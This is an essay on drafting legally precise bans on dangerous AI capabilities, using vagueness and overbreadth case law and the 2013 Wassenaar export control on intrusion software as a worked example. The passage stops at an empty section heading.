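# Writing Legally Precise Bans on Dangerous AI Capabilities

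## What a legal ban has to specify

A capability ban is a law that forbids people to build, keep, supply or run an AI system able to do a specific dangerous thing. Most AI laws so far only require companies to publish safety plans or report serious incidents, and otherwise let them build what they like. Lawmakers have now also proposed banning systems that copy themselves, improve themselves or surpass human control. Governments have faced a similar problem since the early 2000s in writing laws against the programs that people use to break into computers. Several of those laws also applied to people who defend computers.

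Most readers would understand the worry behind a ban that reads "no AI may copy itself", but no court could apply it. An AI model is physically a large file of numbers, called the *model weights*. Developers find these numbers by *training*, in which a program runs examples through the model, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error, over an enormous number of repetitions. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can then run the model. A company with a popular chatbot runs the same weights on many machines at once, and its server software starts more copies when traffic rises. The ban leaves unclear whether the AI is copying itself in this case. It is also unclear whether the ban would cover an AI agent (a model that can operate other software) that starts the extra copies at an engineer's request, or one that puts the file on a backup disk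 where nobody ever runs it. The ban also addresses the wrong party, since a court can fine a company or imprison a person but can do neither to a model.

To work as law, a ban must specify the item it covers, the forbidden act, the mental element, the exemptions, the trigger, and who decides doubtful cases.

### The parts of a prohibition

The *item* is the thing the law is about. A drafter can describe it by how it is built, what it can do or what its maker intended it for, or can list named products. Drafters often borrow the description from other laws. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) traces nearly all legal definitions of AI to four sources, which drafters have reused whole in laws with quite different goals. One source is a 2018 US defence statute that offers five alternative descriptions of AI. Part of the first covers any artificial system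 that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets". Congress wanted the Department of Defense to plan and budget with a common vocabulary. The breadth does little harm there, but in a criminal ban the same words would cover a spam filter.

The *forbidden act* is what a person must do with the item to break the law: develop, possess, supply, export or use it. For an AI model, these would mean training it, holding the weights, selling or publishing them, sending them abroad, and running them. The choice of act determines who is covered and when. A ban on use applies only once somebody has run the dangerous system. Violations of a ban on possession are easier to prove, but the ban also covers people who have done nothing with the item, including a researcher who keeps it to study it. A ban on development applies earliest, when the developer may not know what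 the finished system will be able to do. The drafter also has to specify whom the ban covers. Cavello and colleagues point out that companion terms such as "developer" and "deployer" often matter as much as the definition of AI itself, and that these tend to get left out when someone copies a definition from one law into another.

The *mental element* is what a person must know, intend or disregard to be guilty. Criminal law divides it into levels. A person acts intentionally if they act in order to bring about the result, knowingly if they are aware of the relevant facts, and recklessly if they see a serious risk and go ahead. Some offences have no mental element, so an honest mistake is no defence.

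*Exemptions* exclude people or purposes that the definition would otherwise cover, such as police officers or licensed trades. The drafter has to decide which side must prove whether an exemption applies. If the burden is on the defendant, someone doing lawful work may be arrested and tried before the exemption protects them.

The *trigger* is the fact that makes the duty apply. For a shop, it may be the first sale of a listed product. For an AI developer, it could be the amount of computation used in training or the result of a test. A good trigger is something the person can observe before acting. A model "becoming dangerous" is a poor trigger because the developer may find out only afterwards.

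Finally, someone has to decide whether a ban covers a doubtful case. A jury does this after the event, while an agency can do it beforehand by granting licences or keeping a list. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The decision accepts that Congress may still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, so Cavello and colleagues go too far in concluding that Congress can no longer delegate definitions to agencies. But the grant now has to be in the text. If a drafter leaves a term vague without one, judges will settle its meaning.

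### Vagueness, overbreadth and under-inclusion

Suppose a town council wants a law about tools after a run of burglaries, and its first draft reads, "No one may carry suspicious tools." This draft is *vague* because residents can't tell from it what to leave at home, and police officers can't tell whom to stop.

Suppose a councillor proposes that "no one may carry a tool that can open a lock without its key." The rule is fairly clear, but it would stop locksmiths from doing their jobs. It also covers a landlord's drill and possibly a hairpin. The rule is *overbroad*, meaning that it forbids legitimate conduct along with the conduct it is meant to prevent.

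The council then narrows the ban to "lock picks", which it defines as thin steel hooks under a certain width, and burglars switch to crowbars. The law is now *under-inclusive*, because it misses conduct the council meant to ban. It is also still overbroad, because it bans tools the locksmith needs.

Fixing one flaw in a definition can also create another. A narrower definition leaves gaps, and the natural way to close them is a catch-all such as "or any similar tool", which makes the definition vague again. One solution lawyers have long used is to stop refining the description of the tool and add a condition about the person's intent, as in "carrying a tool that can open a lock, with intent to burgle".

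### How courts test for vagueness

In the United States, courts can strike down a law for being too vague. The Constitution bars the government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, and judges read this as forbidding punishment under laws too unclear to follow. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) gives three reasons, which later cases repeat. First, people need a reasonable chance to know what the law prohibits so they can act accordingly. Second, without explicit standards, police, judges and juries will make policy case by case. Third, when a vague law touches on speech, people avoid things they have a right to do for fear of breaking it.

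In 1969 Richard Grayned joined about 200 people demonstrating beside an Illinois high school, and he was convicted under a city ordinance against wilfully making a noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The Supreme Court thought it a close question whether the ordinance was too vague, but upheld it. Drawing on earlier Illinois decisions, the Court read "tends to disturb" as covering only actual or imminent disruption. It also noted that the noise had to be incompatible with normal school activity and had to have caused the disruption. The standard for clarity is not severe. As Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote, "Condemned to the use of words, we can never expect mathematical certainty." But a clearly worded law can still fail because of a badly chosen exemption. A second ordinance in the same case banned picketing within 150 feet of a school, and the Court struck it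 down because it exempted peaceful picketing in labour disputes, which denied other demonstrators equal protection.

Telling officials how to enforce a ban matters at least as much as telling citizens what it forbids. Californian police detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in two years under a statute that required people who loitered or wandered the streets to give "credible and reliable" identification on request. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the statute down because it contained no standard for what counted as such identification. The state's lawyers confirmed that the test was whether the officer was satisfied, so a jogger without papers might only need to give his name and address, or might have to answer questions about his route. The Court described minimal guidelines for law enforcement as the more important part of the vagueness doctrine.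 It also repeated a warning from 1876 about a legislature that would "set a net large enough to catch all possible offenders" and leave the courts to sort out who belonged in it. I think that is the right answer to any sponsor who defends a sweeping definition by promising that prosecutors will be sensible.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a criminal law is void if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or is so standardless that it invites arbitrary enforcement. The case concerned a federal law that set a 15-year minimum sentence for certain armed offenders with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". One clause of the definition covered any crime that involves "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges applying it had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how risky that was,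 and could not consider what the defendant had actually done. After trying to make sense of the clause in four earlier cases, the Court struck it down as too vague.

The Court deliberately left alone the many criminal laws with phrases like "substantial risk", because those apply to what somebody did on a particular occasion. Similarly, an AI law banning "models that pose a serious risk" would probably run into the *Johnson* problem if a judge had to imagine the typical use of a typical model. It would be easier to defend if the judge could examine a particular system and a record of its behaviour.

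European law has a similar requirement, called legal certainty. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows punishment only for what was already an offence in law, and the European Court of Human Rights takes this to mean that the law must define offences clearly. A person must be able to foresee to a reasonable degree, with legal advice if need be, what consequences an act may have. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling medicines unlawfully argued that the definition of "medicinal product" was too unclear to show whether it covered products such as vitamin C. The court accepted that the definition had a grey area but ruled against him, partly because people who run a business can be expected to take advice. The European Union's Court of Justice also applies a principle of legal certainty to EU legislation. An AI company with a legal department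 should not expect courts in Europe or the United States to readily excuse confusion about borderline cases.

### What overbreadth means in an American court

A clear law can still be overbroad, but in American constitutional law that word covers much less than the locksmith's problem. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* explains that people whose own conduct a law plainly and validly covers ordinarily cannot challenge it because it might be unconstitutional when applied to someone else. Courts make an exception for free speech, on the theory that people whom a law has frightened into silence will never challenge it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973) kept that exception small by requiring that the overbreadth be both real and substantial relative to the law's legitimate reach, particularly where the law regulates conduct and not merely speech.

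Challenges of this kind sometimes succeed. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on depictions of animal cruelty because a substantial number of its applications were unconstitutional. But the Court upheld the law challenged in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen had sold more than 450 noncitizens a worthless "adult adoption" route to citizenship, and prosecutors charged him under a law against encouraging or inducing unlawful immigration. An appeals court feared that those verbs would cover someone who told an undocumented migrant to take shelter in a natural disaster. The justices instead gave the verbs their criminal-law meaning, which is soliciting or assisting an offence with the intent to bring about a specific unlawful act. They found that the law, read this way, reached little or no protected speech, and said that a court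 should strike a law down for overbreadth only when the ratio of unconstitutional applications to constitutional ones is "lopsided".

A locksmith barred from carrying picks has no overbreadth claim, because carrying picks is not speech. The same is true of a computer security researcher, except to the extent that courts treat code as speech.

### "Designed or marketed for use"

Hoffman Estates, Illinois, had a problem much like that of the town with the burglars. Its shops sold pipes, clips and rolling papers to cannabis smokers, but many of these items also had innocent uses. In 1978 the village made it unlawful to sell, without a licence, any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The licence cost $150, and the shop had to record each buyer's name and address for the police. Flipside, a store that sold records, jewellery and smoking accessories, sued before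 the village had enforced the ordinance against it. A federal appeals court found the wording vague, worrying that it might cover ordinary pipes, or paper clips sold next to *Rolling Stone*. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling without a dissent in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982).

The justices held that "designed for use" refers to the manufacturer's design and covers at least those items whose objective features lead people to use them mainly with illegal drugs. The police chief testified that he had never seen anyone use a roach clip, which holds the end of a cannabis cigarette, for anything but smoking cannabis. The phrase does not cover an ordinary pipe. "Marketed for use" concerns the retailer. Flipside had displayed *Marijuana Grower's Guide* and similar books close to its pipes and coloured papers. The Court reasoned that a retailer could scarcely market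 goods for a use without intending that use, so the phrase itself requires intent, and a seller who acts with that intent has had fair warning.

Purpose and knowledge can narrow a definition that is too broad. The word "pipe" covers pipes for both tobacco and cannabis, but how the maker designed a pipe and how the seller displayed it often show which use was intended.

The case may be of limited help to someone drafting a criminal ban. The village was regulating businesses, and courts expect businesses to read the law and ask about anything unclear. The village had a procedure for asking, which Flipside never used. The top fine for a first offence was $500. The ordinance required a licence and banned only sales to minors, and the village conceded in the preamble that it could not ban the items themselves. The Court also asked whether the ordinance was vague in *all* its applications, so one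 clear case was enough to save it. By the time of *Johnson* the justices had rejected that test, at least as a general rule. They cited an old law against "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, which the Court had voided even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would clearly be unjust. The village's own witnesses, including the attorney who drafted the ordinance, were also confused about which items it covered, but the Court left that problem for a later case.

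Flipside also argued that the ordinance would catch innocent uses, and the U.S. Supreme Court quickly rejected the argument. The Court reasoned that regulating goods with both lawful and unlawful uses is a rational way to discourage drug use, which was all the Constitution required. Even if a state court read the ordinance as a ban on every pipe, a seller of corncob pipes could not call it vague. A law can therefore be far too broad as policy and still be constitutional. Legislators who want to protect legitimate work have to write that protection into the statute, because a court usually will not supply it.

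Drafters of criminal laws used the same method. According to a federal appeals court opinion published by Justia, the US Drug Enforcement Administration's model statute clarifies a general definition with examples and relevant factors, then adds an intent requirement to reduce the remaining uncertainty. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994) upheld a similar federal criminal law, which covered equipment "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court read that phrase as an objective description of the goods. It also held that the seller must know that buyers were likely to use the goods with illegal drugs, but need not know that the statute classed them as paraphernalia. By contrast, the Court's *Chicago v. Morales* (1999) struck down a loitering ordinance. The lead opinion distinguished *Hoffman Estates* partly because Chicago's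 ordinance was a criminal law that required no particular mental state.

*Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the Texas Law Review, objects that adding a mental element does not really rescue a vague law. A mental element usually concerns the facts that make conduct illegal and does not require the person to know that the law covers them. The objection looks correct when the mental element is knowledge. A programmer can know everything about the code on her laptop and have no idea whether it is legally a "hacking tool". Purpose is different, since someone who means to burgle a house hardly needs to know which tools the statute covers. But a purpose requirement has a serious drawback for AI, because a ban that depends on bad purpose would miss a developer who trains a dangerous model by accident or out of curiosity.

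### The same tool in different hands

*Posters 'N' Things* left open how the law would treat a legitimate merchant who sold only scales, razor blades and mirrors, which drug dealers and ordinary people both use. Lawyers call goods with both legitimate and harmful uses *dual-use*, and such goods are the norm in computer security.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owner did not allow, such as a login page that lets in anyone who types a certain malformed password. An *exploit* is code or a method that takes advantage of such a flaw. *Malware* is software made to damage, spy on or take over a computer without authorisation from its owner or administrator. Malware often contains an exploit, but it doesn't need one if the victim can be tricked into installing it, for example by opening a fake invoice.

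In *penetration testing*, a system's owner asks testers to break into it. The testers look for vulnerabilities, run exploits against them, and report how far they got. Their exploit may be byte-for-byte identical to a thief's. Researchers who find a flaw often write an exploit to convince the software's maker that the flaw is real, and antivirus companies keep large collections of malware so that their products can recognise it. The phrase "designed for use" therefore distinguishes lawful from unlawful items much less well here than it did with roach clips. The owner's permission is what makes the break-in a service rather than a crime, and the code doesn't show whether the owner gave it. Even so, the governments that agreed an export control on "intrusion software" in 2013 defined it by its technical features.

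## The 2013 export control on intrusion software and why its definition failed

An *export control* is a law that requires a government licence to send listed items abroad or provide them to foreign persons. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agrees on what to list. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, describe it as the successor to a Cold War committee that Western governments used to keep weapons technology from the Soviet bloc and China. By the end of 2013 it had 41 members, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China, Israel or Brazil. Its list covers conventional weapons and many dual-use goods, from lasers to machine tools.

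The Wassenaar Arrangement has no legal force of its own. Members can't veto one another's sales, and each decides how to put the list into national law. According to New America's *A Guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Israel's export law referred to the list "as periodically updated", so new entries applied there at once even though Israel was not a member. South Africa's law referred to the 2010 list, so later additions had no effect there until the law was amended. Officials in dozens of countries would therefore each interpret a definition agreed in Vienna, and no common court or agency could settle doubtful cases.

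### The spyware trade

Britain proposed the new control. According to Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*, the proposal concerned "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)". The expected targets were FinFisher, made by Britain's Gamma International, and Remote Control System, made by Italy's Hacking Team. Police forces and intelligence agencies used these products to infect a person's phone or computer and secretly copy its contents. Silicon UK reported that both companies had faced criticism after their code turned up in countries with poor human rights records. Eurasia Review's *Exporting Surveillance* mentions reports that Ethiopia's government had used European kits to spy on people living in the United States and Britain.

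Collin Anderson's *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, written for the digital rights group Access, draws heavily on surveillance companies' own catalogues and manuals to show how the business works. FinFisher charged at least €1,170 for each device a customer wanted to watch. A 2010 contract for a customer in Oman included 45 billable days of network analysis, installation, training and other work. Anderson writes that FinFisher equipment in Turkmenistan gave the authorities access to all of the country's international internet traffic. A company that spends weeks on site knows who its customer is, so the trade looks well suited to export licensing.

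### The definition

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) records the new control as of 4 December 2013. FinFisher and Hacking Team had boasted that their products could get past antivirus software, and the drafters based their definition of *intrusion software* on that feature. To meet the definition, a program must pass both an evasion test and an effect test.

A program meets the evasion test if it is "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", which are techniques that make sure code runs safely. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015), which kept the 2013 wording, gives three examples of these countermeasures. *Data execution prevention* stops a computer from running instructions that an attacker has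 put in memory reserved for data. *Address space layout randomisation* loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker doesn't know where to find them. *Sandboxing* limits a program to some of the computer's resources.

A program passes the effect test if it takes data from a device, changes data on it, or modifies the "standard execution path of a program or process" so that the computer runs "externally provided instructions". An execution path is the sequence of instructions a computer follows as it runs a program. For example, an attacker could modify a photo viewer's execution path with a malformed picture that makes the viewer run commands hidden in the file instead of displaying it.

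The drafters excluded several kinds of product by name:

- debuggers, which let a programmer pause a running program and look inside it, along with reverse engineering tools and hypervisors (software that runs several virtual computers on one machine);
- digital rights management software, which enforces copy protection;
- software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover equipment, such as a stolen laptop.

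The 2013 definition of intrusion software excluded debuggers but not penetration testing or security research. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* found it unclear why the experts had thought of debuggers but not of the other two.

Two general notes also exempt some items from this part of the list. One exempts software that shops sell to anyone without restriction, provided the buyer can install it without much help from the supplier. It also exempts software "in the public domain", which here means software that people may pass on freely. The other note exempts basic scientific research and public domain "technology", the list's word for technical know-how.

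### Controlling the tools and sparing the exploits

Nobody needs a licence to export intrusion software itself. The new entries apply to what surrounds it:

- **4.A.5** covers systems and equipment made specially for the "generation" of intrusion software, or for operating it, delivering it or communicating with it.
- **4.D.4** covers software made specially for the same purposes.
- **4.E.1.c** covers technology for the development of intrusion software.

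The drafters had practical reasons for this indirect structure. John King, a British export control official, gave two in slides published as the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Every instance of intrusion software is different, and under a direct control, any infected computer could be an export violation. A traveller could break the law by taking a phone with spyware on it abroad. After speaking to people involved in the negotiations, Privacy International reported another reason, that a control on malware would stop researchers and antivirus companies from sending each other samples.

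Negotiators gave a similar account, according to a post on Just Security, an online forum on law and national security. They wanted to curb large commercial surveillance systems such as FinFisher without restricting exploits, malware or *rootkits* (programs that hide an intruder's presence), which researchers often use for legitimate purposes. Privacy International concluded that even an exploit for an undisclosed flaw would need no licence, because the control covers only items specially made to build, deliver or instruct intrusion software, not everything useful to an intruder.

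Controlling the tools used to create and operate intrusion software, rather than the intrusion software itself, was a reasonable response to the problem that a tester's exploit and a thief's may be identical. This approach assumes that the definition of intrusion software is sound and that defenders don't need such tools themselves.

### What "standard" execution means

The drafters wanted to describe what a product can do without judging anyone's intentions. This appeals to a licensing office, which can examine a product more easily than a motive. Sergey Bratus's *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (2015) argues that they failed because of the word "standard".

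Bratus, a computer scientist, argues that the "standard execution path" of a program can only be the path its programmers intended, because a standard in computing describes how a device or program is supposed to work. Defining "standard" as what happens most of the time doesn't help, because programs have to handle rare events correctly, and many contain old features that hardly anyone uses but that programmers have kept for compatibility. Bratus cites the Shellshock vulnerability as a case where developers could say only in hindsight, after attackers had begun to use a feature, that they had never meant it to work that way. In some such cases, he writes, that hindsight came more than 20 years later.

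Bratus next argues that nobody can, in general, work out from code what its author intended. A flawed program does exactly what its instructions tell the computer to do. Asking the programmers may not help either, since they can be honestly wrong about how their own program behaves. If a reliable method existed, finding vulnerabilities would be simple and the world would hardly need the control. Bratus concludes that intrusion software, as defined, is whatever makes a program do something its programmers did not intend, so a definition that was supposed to avoid intent depends on it completely.

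The steps seem right, but the conclusion is less damaging than it sounds. Courts regularly infer intent from circumstances, as the U.S. Supreme Court did with roach clips, and the makers of the photo viewer clearly didn't want it to obey hidden commands. Intent will be hard to judge for some exploits, but not for most. The more serious problem is that the definition refers, in effect, to the intentions of the programmers of the software under attack, which a defender may also have to override. As Bratus points out, a patch also changes a program's execution path by adding instructions from outside, and defenders must sometimes patch software whose designers made no provision for it. A patch differs from a break-in because the computer's owner permits it, but the definition never mentions the owner's permission. Its main fault is therefore overbreadth, though it is also vague in some cases.

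Bratus's argument also doesn't apply to much of the definition. A program can meet the effect test by copying data, as commercial spyware does, regardless of how it affects standard execution. Critics often forgot the evasion test too. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, call the phrase about execution paths the centrepiece of the definition. They cite the Firefox browser's more than ten thousand add-ons, which mix outside code with the browser's own. But an ordinary add-on doesn't need to hide from antivirus software or defeat a protection, so it isn't intrusion software. Ruohonen and Kimppa also overlook the evasion test when they worry that firewalls and antivirus products extract data. Burns (2013), an export lawyer, did try to address it. He suggested that antivirus software might qualify because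 it defeats the countermeasures of viruses, although the text's explanation of "protective countermeasures" doesn't fit that reading well.

Bratus replies that any exploit worth studying will meet the evasion test, because attacks that can't get past modern protections no longer work and researchers have little use for them. This holds for attacks that corrupt a computer's memory, but Ruohonen and Kimppa note that many vulnerabilities, especially in websites, are errors of logic that can be exploited without outside instructions. An exploit for a login page that wrongly accepts a malformed password, for instance, needn't defeat randomisation, sandboxing or any other listed protection, so it may fall outside the definition even if it exposes all of a company's records. The evasion test therefore misses some dangerous attacks while covering most of the exploits that specialists in memory protection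 work on.

### How the control on tools grew

The drafters expected the controlled tools to be a narrower category than intrusion software itself. Bratus, Locasto and Shubina argued the opposite in a 2014 draft. Programmers automate what they used to do by hand, moving useful code out of individual programs into shared libraries, and later into tools that write the code for them. Exploit development has followed the same path. Under the 2013 text, code that was uncontrolled as part of an exploit could need a licence once its author moved it into a tool that generates exploits. The drafters gave no way to tell when that happens.

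A Just Security article raised a similar problem with delivery. It expressed doubt that a security auditor's rootkit really differs from the program she uses to install it. It argued that if the controlled item is the line of code that tells a computer to install the rootkit, controlling it would do little to keep surveillance software from repressive governments.

Defenders particularly need *automatic exploit generation* software, which searches a program for flaws and builds working exploits for them. A large program contains many bugs, most of them useless to an attacker. A working exploit proves that a particular bug is dangerous, so developers can fix it first. But the control entry uses the word "generation", which describes what this software does.

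Two older entries widened the control further. Entry 4.D.1.a covers software for developing or producing the equipment and software listed in this category, which now included the hacking tools. Entry 4.E.1.a covers technology for developing, producing or using the same items, so it can apply to know-how for using a listed tool. Anderson seems to have overlooked this second entry when he concluded that the technology control extended only to development, and that user training and support after a sale would therefore not be controlled.

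The new technology entry, 4.E.1.c, was the widest because it lacked the two-tier structure. It covers know-how for developing intrusion software itself. Under a literal reading, a researcher could send a foreign company an exploit without a licence, but might need one to explain how to build it. The exemption for public knowledge doesn't solve this, because researchers commonly explain a flaw to the software's maker in private, so that the maker can fix it before criminals find out. Anderson thought this result would contradict the purpose of the control, and he urged officials not to read the text that way. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2017 slides say that no licence is needed for some items, including reports made under bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who find flaws. These reassurances about enforcement only work if every government gives the same ones. In 2015, the US had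 proposed a much broader interpretation.

### Four programs under the 2013 text

To make clearer where the definition fails, the table shows the results of applying it to real software: a programmer's library, an ordinary updater, a toolkit for penetration testers and a commercial spyware suite.

| Program | Evasion test | Effect test | Tool for intrusion software? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
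| Microsoft's Detours library | Only on a broad reading of "defeat" | Passes | Arguable | Probably not, if publicly available |
| Automatic updater | Fails | Passes | No | No |
| Penetration-testing framework | Its exploits usually pass | Its exploits pass | Yes | Yes, unless publicly available |
| FinFisher spyware suite | Its implant passes | Its implant passes | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft's Detours lets a programmer intercept a program's calls to Windows by rewriting the beginning of a Windows function in memory, so that each call goes to the programmer's own code. A company might use it to record what a program does, or to repair a flaw in old software that has no update mechanism. Malware authors use it too. Detours clearly passes the effect test, since its purpose is to redirect execution. Bratus and colleagues write that it fits the definition squarely, but they don't show that Microsoft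 designed it to hide from anything or to break a protection. They rely on a broad reading of "defeat", under which software may qualify merely because it works reliably while a protection is switched on.

If an official accepted that reading, Detours would count as intrusion software, and its bundled utilities for attaching code to other programs might count as delivery tools. The exclusion for debuggers might not help. Bratus and colleagues imagine a judge deciding that a component without a graphical interface is not a debugger, even though debuggers contain such components. Microsoft could also argue that it had not "specially designed" Detours for intrusion. Anderson treats that phrase as a defined term that sets a high bar, but the list puts its defined terms in quotation marks and "specially designed" has none. Privacy International found that most countries had no definition of it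 either. The general note on publicly available software would most likely exempt Detours, but it would not protect a firm that wrote a similar library and shared it only with a foreign partner.

An **automatic updater** downloads a new version of a program and replaces the old files. It passes the effect test because it changes system data, but it fails the evasion test because it works openly and doesn't need to get around any protection. It therefore isn't intrusion software, and the servers that send out the updates aren't controlled tools. The answer is less certain for *hot patching*, in which an administrator repairs a program while it is running. The patching software typically scans memory to find the components that randomisation has moved. Bratus and colleagues argue that this "defeats" randomisation because it reveals the locations that the protection hides. If they are right,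 a tool that generates hot patches could need a licence.

A penetration-testing framework such as Metasploit combines exploits with software for aiming them at a computer and controlling it afterwards. Most of the exploits count as intrusion software, which itself needs no licence. But 4.D.4 covers software that delivers intrusion software or communicates with it, as the framework does, and none of the exclusions applies. Metasploit needs no licence only because it is open source and anyone can download it. A commercial framework sold only to vetted security professionals isn't publicly available, so it does need one. The rule therefore favours a developer who gives an attack tool to everyone, including criminals, over one who screens customers.

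Anderson had concluded that the control applied only to products with no purpose other than surveillance. The 2017 slides contradict this, giving a malware toolkit for law enforcement and penetration testing software as examples of controlled items. The only penetration testing software they list as uncontrolled is open source.

The control worked as the drafters hoped for FinFisher. The suite's implant, FinSpy, hides from antivirus software and copies data from the device, so it is intrusion software and is itself exempt. But the customer also needs FinSpy Agent to operate the implants and FinSpy Master to collect what they send back, and 4.D.4 covers both. 4.A.5 covers FinFly ISP, a device installed at an internet provider that inserts the implant into files as people download them. The exclusion for tracking equipment doesn't apply, because the phones' owners don't know that the software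 is there. The note about public availability doesn't apply either, because FinFisher is sold only to governments and comes with a great deal of support.

That same note exempts cheaper spyware. BlackShades cost $40 for unlimited use, and its makers sold it openly. Government-linked attackers have used it against dissidents, yet Anderson lists it among the products that the control does not cover. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had pressed for controls, warned in December 2013 that "some dangerous technologies will not be controlled, whereas other harmless ones might be" (quoted in cyberwar.nl, *"Intrusion software" now export-controlled as "dual-use" under Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2013).

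FinFisher and a commercial penetration-testing product get the same result at every step of the definition. Anderson could easily tell them apart, but he did it by reading sales brochures, looking at who the customers were, and checking whether each product worked only with a particular implant. He recommended that export officials do the same, which is much like judging what a shop's pipes are for by the cannabis books next to them. This is probably the right approach, but the drafters put none of those facts into the text.

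### Exfiltration software as a replacement

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues wanted to protect dissidents too, and they offered a new definition. A spy has to get the data out of the device, they reasoned, so governments should control software that sends data out without permission. Their *exfiltration software* is software designed to transmit data that it did not create, or data derived from it, unless one of three exceptions applies:

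- the creator of the data has given informed permission;
- a user or administrator of the computer has given informed permission;
- systems software that a user or administrator set up supplies the data as part of "routine and expected behavior".

The definition also covers software designed to send data out of a network, if it runs or was installed without the direction of a user or administrator of that network. Informed permission must be explicit and given through an interface that makes clear the purpose, the scope and every recipient. The paper concludes that the definition would not cover web shops, targeted advertising, phone apps or research on identifying browsers.

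This definition excludes Detours, which changes code in memory but sends no data, so nobody has to argue about what "standard" or "defeat" means. It excludes hot patching for the same reason.

The updater is a little less safe under this definition than it was before. It usually sends the vendor's server the version installed on the computer, and perhaps the name of the operating system. The updater didn't create that information, but the operating system normally supplies it, so the exception for routine behaviour probably applies. "Expected" raises some of the same trouble as "standard", since somebody has to say who expects what. The part of the definition about networks has no exception for routine behaviour. If an office buys a printer with an updater already installed, and the printer starts reporting to its manufacturer without anyone in the office having told it to, the updater is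 exfiltration software on a literal reading.

The new definition covers FinSpy because the implant sends out messages and recordings without the owner's knowledge. It doesn't cover FinUSB, a device that only puts the implant onto a computer. Bratus and colleagues meant to remove the separate tier of tools, so a government could buy such devices without a licence. A program that plants false evidence on a dissident's laptop and sends nothing back would not be covered either, although changing data was enough to meet the 2013 effect test. The new definition also leaves a gap by accepting permission from "a user or administrator". An employer who administers a worker's phone could give permission to spy on the worker, and so could an abusive partner who set up the phone.

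Controlling the implant directly also brings back the problem the two tiers were meant to solve. An antivirus company that emailed a captured copy of FinSpy to a colleague abroad would be exporting exfiltration software, and so, in principle, would the traveller with the infected phone. A new exemption for research samples might cover the antivirus company, but Bratus and colleagues didn't include one.

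The penetration-testing framework remains the hardest case. Testers may copy a file from the client's server to their own computer to prove that they got in. The client has agreed to this in a contract, but the definition requires permission through an interface. A drafter could easily add contracts to the definition. The harder problem is that permission applies to a particular use of the software, while an export control classifies the product. Someone may use the same copy of the framework to take files with the owner's consent one day and without it the next, and the licensing officer has to decide before either happens.

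## How the intrusion software control was rewritten

In May 2015 the US government proposed to leave nearly all of those decisions to licensing officers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence to export the listed tools and know-how to any country except Canada. The bureau, which licenses dual-use exports for the Commerce Department, proposed almost no exceptions beyond exports to or on behalf of the US government. It also proposed to remove the usual exemption for mass-market software, so a tool could have needed a licence even if it was on sale to the general public.

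### The American draft and its critics

The bureau said that the draft covered penetration-testing products, and that controlled know-how included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". Officers would tend to approve exports to American companies and their subsidiaries in most countries, to established business partners in friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. They would judge other applications case by case, partly on human rights grounds. But they would by default refuse any product that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists. Applicants had to say whether their product had such capabilities, and hand over the relevant source code if the bureau asked.

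The presumption of denial for zero-day capabilities was the worst part of the draft. A testing framework that lets its users add new exploits supports zero-days, and a researcher who reports a new flaw to the company that can fix it is describing one. The bureau would therefore have refused by default to license some of the exports that defenders most need to make. It did admit that it didn't know how the rule would affect business, and it asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research. It also expected to soften the effect by issuing broad licences.

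Almost 300 comments arrived. According to the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal, many commenters said the entries covered more than the drafters intended and described the items inaccurately. Many also objected to the burden of licensing ordinary security work, and many thought the control on know-how could cripple research.

Bratus (2015), who had already criticised the word "standard" in the definition, sent one of the more detailed comments. Many of his graduate students at Dartmouth College were foreign nationals. US law treats giving controlled know-how to a foreign national inside the country as a *deemed export*, so he might have needed a licence to share it with his own students. The exemption for published work wouldn't have helped much, because his group could study the security of electricity-grid devices only by signing confidentiality agreements with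 the companies involved.

The bureau had tried to reassure researchers that they could still send each other exploits and malware samples. Bratus answered that researchers also need to explain why an attack works and how to find others like it. He pointed to defensive tools that the draft seemed to cover. Analysts run captured malware on isolated test systems that communicate with it, and the draft controlled software specially designed for "communication with" intrusion software. Another example involved *ransomware*, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Cisco had released a program that used a zero-day in one piece of ransomware to recover the key and unlock the files. That program was itself an exploit, so the tools for delivering it could have needed a licence.

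### How much harm the control did

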